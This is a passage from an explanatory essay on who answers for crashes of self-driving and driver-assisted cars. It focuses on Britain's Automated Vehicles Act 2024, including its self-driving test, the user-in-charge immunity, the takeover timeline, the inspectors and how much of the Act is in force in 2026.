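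But the data do not show why he pressed the pedal. He might have mistaken it for the brake, fallen ill, acted deliberately or misunderstood what the car would do. In each case, pressing the pedal would be a cause of Avila's death, but he could deserve anything from very little blame to a great deal. Notebookcheck reports that he faces a manslaughter charge, which a court will have to decide partly on his state of mind.

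Tesla's share of the blame is also unsettled. The software probably did not accelerate the car, and many news reports took the pedal data to mean that the software was not to blame. A separate question is whether a car whose software is following a street with a 30-mile-per-hour limit should allow full acceleration toward a house without any check. Drivers sometimes need to accelerate hard to escape danger, so a car that blocked it could also kill someone. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and Tesla already faces a lawsuit over the death, according to a headline in Transport Topics.

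### Can shared responsibility leave nobody answerable?

A wider view of causes can make it easier for everyone who contributed to a crash to blame someone else. The manufacturer can cite the driver's duty to watch, the driver can cite the manufacturer's design, and both can cite the regulator that allowed the car on the road. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap. George and colleagues describe how one can begin in partial automation, when drivers do not understand how well a system can react and manufacturers use disclaimers to distance themselves from what it does. Better technology will not remove the problem. The ethical analysis *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* assumes that automated cars will crash less than the average driver, but still asks who should be responsible for the crashes that remain.

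One reply is that finding another cause does not cancel anyone's duty. Stanton and colleagues identified 19 actors in the Tempe crash, but that number did not reduce Vasquez's duty to watch the road. Two people who each ignore a duty can both be fully to blame. Responsibility seems to shrink as more people share it largely because of percentages like those in the Florida verdict. Those percentages must add up to 100 because they divide a sum of money, but moral blame has no fixed total.

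This reply works when somebody has neglected a duty, but not when many people each made a reasonable decision and the combination killed someone. In that case, perhaps nobody deserves blame, and looking for a culprit is likely to produce a moral crumple zone. The victim's family still needs compensation, and someone still needs to correct the fault. The law can assign both tasks without blaming anyone, for example by making an insurer pay and requiring the manufacturer to repair the system.

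The experiments also suggest that blaming no one is the less likely danger. Participants readily held the driver responsible when there was one, and the car and its maker when there was not. A distributed account would more often shift some attention from the driver to the people who designed her task than let everyone escape blame.

Courts can do this, but only slowly and after the harm is done. More than six years passed between the crash in Key Largo and the verdict, and the appeal could still overturn it. Manufacturers complain that they cannot predict such verdicts, and the business groups supporting Tesla warn that companies will respond by leaving out new safety features. Awad and colleagues worry instead that juries will ask too little of manufacturers. Both concerns are reasons to settle more of the question before a crash. The tracing condition is another, since it requires designers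 and regulators to identify in advance who will answer for the car and to make sure that this person can. A legislature can also specify who will not have to answer, as Britain's has done by giving some users of self-driving cars immunity from prosecution for how the car drives.

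## Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) is meant to settle, before a crash, what each person and company must do while a car drives itself. It grew out of *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a report by the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, the official bodies that recommend changes to British law. The commissions had received 404 written responses over three rounds of consultation. Ministers cannot yet authorize any car under the Act, so its central rules have never been applied.

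### What counts as self-driving

Respondents wanted a clear line between cars that need a driver's attention and cars that do not. The Law Commissions agreed because of the "problem of passivity", their term for people finding it harder to watch a task than to do it.

A car passes the Act's self-driving test if one of its features can drive it safely and legally, in stated places and conditions, while nobody monitors the car or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A Level 2 system fails this test however well it steers. Uber's test car in Tempe would also have failed, and British law, too, would have treated its operator as an ordinary driver. Remote monitoring counts as well, so a car would fail if an employee elsewhere had to watch it constantly and be ready to brake. Waymo's remote assistants, who wait for questions, would probably not disqualify a car. The Act also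 treats electronic equipment outside a car as part of the car if the two interact. This is close to Hutchins's practice of studying the whole cockpit, at least for machines.

Authorized cars must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver meets. Some respondents to the Law Commissions' consultation would have accepted cars 5% to 10% safer than human drivers, because even that would save lives while the technology improved. Others wanted a much larger margin. They argued that the public does not tolerate deaths caused by bad driving, that an automated bus should be compared with other buses, and that fewer deaths overall could hide extra danger to cyclists or pedestrians. The Law Commissions considered this a political choice and left it to ministers.

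The chosen standard is hard to measure, since crash statistics do not separate careful drivers from the rest. *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (Lightwood, 2026) describes draft principles based on behavior instead, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to road conditions. Under these principles, a regulator could fault a car for driving into a coned-off lane even if it hit nobody.

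### Three roles

| Role | Who holds it | Main duty | What a failure can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized self-driving entity | The maker or developer that puts the car forward for authorization | Keep the car able to pass the self-driving test | Orders to fix the fault or compensate road users, fines, loss of authorization |
| User-in-charge | The person in a position to take control while the car drives | Be fit to drive, and take over when the car properly asks | Prosecution, but not for how the car drives before the takeover period ends |
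| Licensed operator | The organization overseeing a journey with no user-in-charge | Detect problems during the journey and respond to them | Orders, fines, loss of license |

The user-in-charge, roughly the person in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car, cannot be convicted of speeding or dangerous driving for what the car does. The immunity does not cover her own condition, such as being drunk, and she must still have insurance and pay tolls. She loses the immunity if she tampers with the car to make it drive itself where it is not authorized to.

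If the car runs a red light, the regulator deals with the self-driving entity and does not have to prove intent. The entity escapes sanctions if the licensed operator's breach of its own duties wholly caused the violation. The outcome of a British version of the Austin school bus case might depend on this rule, because a remote assistant gave the wrong answer to a query from the car, but the maker could have designed the car to resolve the question itself. The distinction would matter less if one company held both roles, as Waymo might.

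These roles partly address Elish's objection, since a person with no control over the driving does not take the blame for it. They also make clear which company is responsible, as the tracing condition of meaningful human control requires. Under a separate 2018 law, the insurer compensates injured people without proof that anyone was at fault, so they would avoid the years of litigation that preceded the Florida verdict.

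### A late takeover on the motorway

Suppose an authorized car is traveling on a motorway at 70 miles per hour while the woman in the driver's seat watches a film on its screen. The car detects roadworks that it cannot handle and issues a takeover request, which the Act calls a "transition demand". She has 10 seconds to take the wheel but takes it after 14.

| Time | The car's job | Her job | Who may have to answer for a driving offense |
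|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | Drive safely and legally | Stay fit to drive and able to notice a request | The entity, to the regulator |
| 0 to 10 seconds | Keep driving safely and legally | Get ready and take control | The entity, to the regulator |
| 10 to 14 seconds | Signal that time is up, then deal safely with her failure to respond | Take control, which she should already have done | The entity, to the regulator; she may also face a criminal court |
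| After 14 seconds | None, once the feature is off | Drive | She does |

If the car hits a van at seven seconds, she is immune even if she has not looked up. Her immunity ends at ten seconds, when the car has covered 313 meters. But a prosecutor would still have to prove an offense such as careless driving, and the Act does not treat the car's movements as hers if she did not cause them. The entity's duties continue alongside hers while the feature is on.

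She keeps her immunity, however, if the car mishandles her failure to respond, for example by swerving into the van at 12 seconds instead of slowing down safely. She has to produce enough evidence to raise the point, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

By taking over late, she also loses a second protection. If she had taken the wheel at six seconds and hit a cone at eight because of where the car had put her, she would have been immune unless her driving fell below a careful and competent standard. This protection does not cover acts after the ten seconds end, so a person who takes over at 14 seconds and hits the same cone must rely on the narrower exception or on an ordinary defense.

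To claim immunity, she must prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the period had not expired after a valid request. If she says the alarm never sounded, the best evidence is probably in the car's data, which the entity may control. The Philadelphia investigators needed Ford's help to read such data, and a private driver would have less leverage. Clinch warns in *A long road ahead for automated vehicles?* that companies may be slow to release such data.

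The Act requires ministers to aim for requests to take control that anyone who may lawfully sit in the seat can perceive, including people with disabilities, and that give the person enough time to respond. The Law Commissions wanted the requests to combine sound, light and vibration. Under a distributed account of the handover, the car would also have to tell the person what they have missed. The Act does not require this, but ministers could add it when they set the detailed requirements, and Clark's research on spoken handovers suggests what the car might include.

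### Information that companies and authorities must share

Ministers can require companies to collect data and share it with public authorities, insurers and other manufacturers. They can also demand documents and interviews. A company that gives the regulator false safety information, or withholds information it has to provide, commits a crime, and the individuals involved can be imprisoned for up to five years. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. A company may also have to nominate an employee who is responsible for the information and can be prosecuted alongside the company.

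These rules give a company a strong reason to tell the regulator about a danger it has recognized. They help less when knowledge of the danger has not reached the right people inside the company, as happened with what Uber's operators knew about pedestrians. An analyst using the broken-links method would check whether information reaches those people as well as whether it reaches the government.

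Two other provisions concern links between the road and the car. The first lets ministers require authorities to supply data in a standard format on speed limits, roadworks restrictions and other traffic orders. Such data could prevent errors like the outdated speed limit in the Philadelphia Ford's map.

The second lets police direct an automated car by any signal that its equipment "could reasonably be expected to receive and react to". A car that disobeys commits a traffic violation, although one with a user-in-charge may issue a takeover request and relay the instruction to that person. Ten seconds is a long time to relay a command to stop, however. The provision makes the car and its maker responsible for understanding the police, whereas California's 2026 rules mostly connect officers to company staff. Regulators would still have to decide whether a car should recognise a patrol car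 weaving across a motorway as a signal.

### Inspectors who do not assign blame

The Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future harm, not to establish blame or liability. They can look into near misses, search premises with a warrant, and interview a witness before the police do. They may report facts from which a reader could infer blame, but may not give an opinion on it in their reports.

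This suits a distributed view of crashes, because an inspector can trace a failure from the car to its software, its operator or the road authority without choosing a culprit. It also fits Dekker's approach to human error. However, separate inquiries don't remove the fear of prosecution, because the police can still investigate the same crash. A witness may not feel much safer talking to a different official.

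The inspectors' remit is also narrow, covering only incidents that involve authorized automated vehicles or arise from their presence on the road. It would exclude a crash like the two involving BlueCruise unless an authorized car was also involved, even though drivers' misplaced trust in partial automation is one of the best-documented problems in this field. The British investigation body for which Stanton and colleagues compared methods of analyzing accidents was meant to study road collisions more generally.

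### Restricting the word "self-driving"

From January 7, 2027, companies may not use certain terms to market a vehicle to British users unless the government has listed or authorized it as self-driving. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) lists the protected terms, which include "self-driving", "driverless", "autonomous driving" and "drive itself". A carmaker may still advertise "autonomous emergency braking", because the phrase describes one function rather than the whole car. "Autopilot" is not a protected term, but the Act also makes it an offense to market any unauthorized car in a way likely to make people think it can safely drive itself.

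In Lee and See's terms, these rules protect information about a system's purpose. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) shows why that could matter. Its name includes a protected term, but the driver must supervise throughout. Salisbury (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe*, reports that Tesla has renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, and links the change to the company's efforts to win approval there.

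An accurate name can prevent some initial overtrust, but probably not the overtrust that grows with use. Some drivers in Victor and colleagues' track experiment crashed despite training on the car's limits, so a more accurate brochure is unlikely to have prevented those crashes.

### How much is in force in December 2026

Ministers are bringing the Act into force in stages. Since January 1, 2026, the existing offense of tampering with a vehicle has covered its self-driving software, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. The rules on permits for automated taxi and bus services and the power to require traffic data followed on May 15. Applications for a pilot scheme opened a week later.

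The Act's main system cannot start yet, because ministers may not authorize any car until Parliament has approved the safety principles. Lightwood, a transport minister, says the government will submit them in 2027. Until ministers authorize a car, Britain has no users-in-charge to receive the immunity, and the inspectors have no authorized cars to investigate. As of July 2026, the government had not published its response to a consultation on the detailed rules for authorization, data and enforcement.

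Uber and the British company Wayve launched London's first paid rides in self-driving cars on September 3, 2026, under ordinary private hire licenses rather than the new permits. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that a licensed driver must therefore sit behind the wheel, be ready to intervene and remain legally responsible. At that point, no operator in London had completed the first stage of the permit process. The cars still carried drivers on November 1, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026). For now, these drivers have the supervisory job that the Law Commissions considered difficult.

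The national government grants the permits, but a taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. If the authority does not answer within six weeks, the law treats it as having agreed. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) argues that Transport for London should control the permits itself. The committee doubts that safety results from American cities will carry over to London's streets, and heard evidence of "disjointed interactions with emergency services". Khastgir (2026), in *Expert comment Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026*, welcomes the scheme because operators will face regular reassessment instead of receiving an indefinite license.

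### Germany and the United Nations

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires driverless vehicles to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch a vehicle off remotely and approve maneuvers it proposes. Britain makes a licensed organization responsible for oversight. Naming a supervisor makes it clear who must act, but that person could become a moral crumple zone if the company gives them too many vehicles or a poor view of the road. An organization can be held to account for staffing and training, though its managers still have to make sure a particular employee answers each request.

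German law expects users of conditional automation to respond to "obvious circumstances" even without a takeover request, and French law expects them to respond to emergency vehicles. Britain's Law Commissions rejected such duties because someone who is allowed to stop watching the road might not see the problem or hear a siren. They applied the same reasoning to burst tires, which SAE International expects a Level 3 user to notice, and added that even attentive drivers often cannot control the car after a tire bursts.

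United Nations regulations mainly set technical requirements for approving vehicles and leave countries to decide whom to prosecute. Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, has a rule for unanswered takeover requests similar to the British one. Regulation 171 covers assistance systems that a driver must supervise, so the UN rules also distinguish driver assistance from automated driving.

### The unready person and the stopped car

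The most serious criticism of the Act is that it still relies on a person who may not be ready to take over. The Law Commissions acknowledged that there was no clear evidence on how long people need, only reviews suggesting that ten seconds "may be adequate". Eriksson's slowest drivers took more than twice as long, even in non-urgent conditions. A legal deadline that suits the typical person will therefore expose some people to prosecution for being slow.

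The Law Commissions have a good answer to the criticism that the Act simply leaves an unprepared person to handle an emergency. They say that safety must not depend on the user responding to a request to take over. The self-driving entity has to justify how long it gives the user to respond, and the car must reduce the danger if nobody takes over. The Commissions also recommended that users should not sleep and that the car's screen should turn off when a request begins.

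The Act is less convincing on what the car should do when the person fails to respond. The Law Commissions' minimum is a controlled stop in the lane, but a car stopped in a motorway lane is a serious hazard, as the San Antonio crash showed. Ministers could require more capable cars to reach the hard shoulder or an exit where possible. That would cost manufacturers more but protect people in the vehicles behind as well as the person who failed to respond.

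A second criticism concerns drivers of cars that do not qualify as self-driving. The Law Commissions argue that people who stop paying attention should not be held accountable for failing to notice problems, yet a Level 2 driver remains responsible for watching the road throughout. This is because a Level 2 car may have no other safeguard, and excusing its driver would remove the duty without replacing it. But drivers are equally passive in both kinds of car, and the Act does little for Level 2 drivers beyond requiring more honest marketing.
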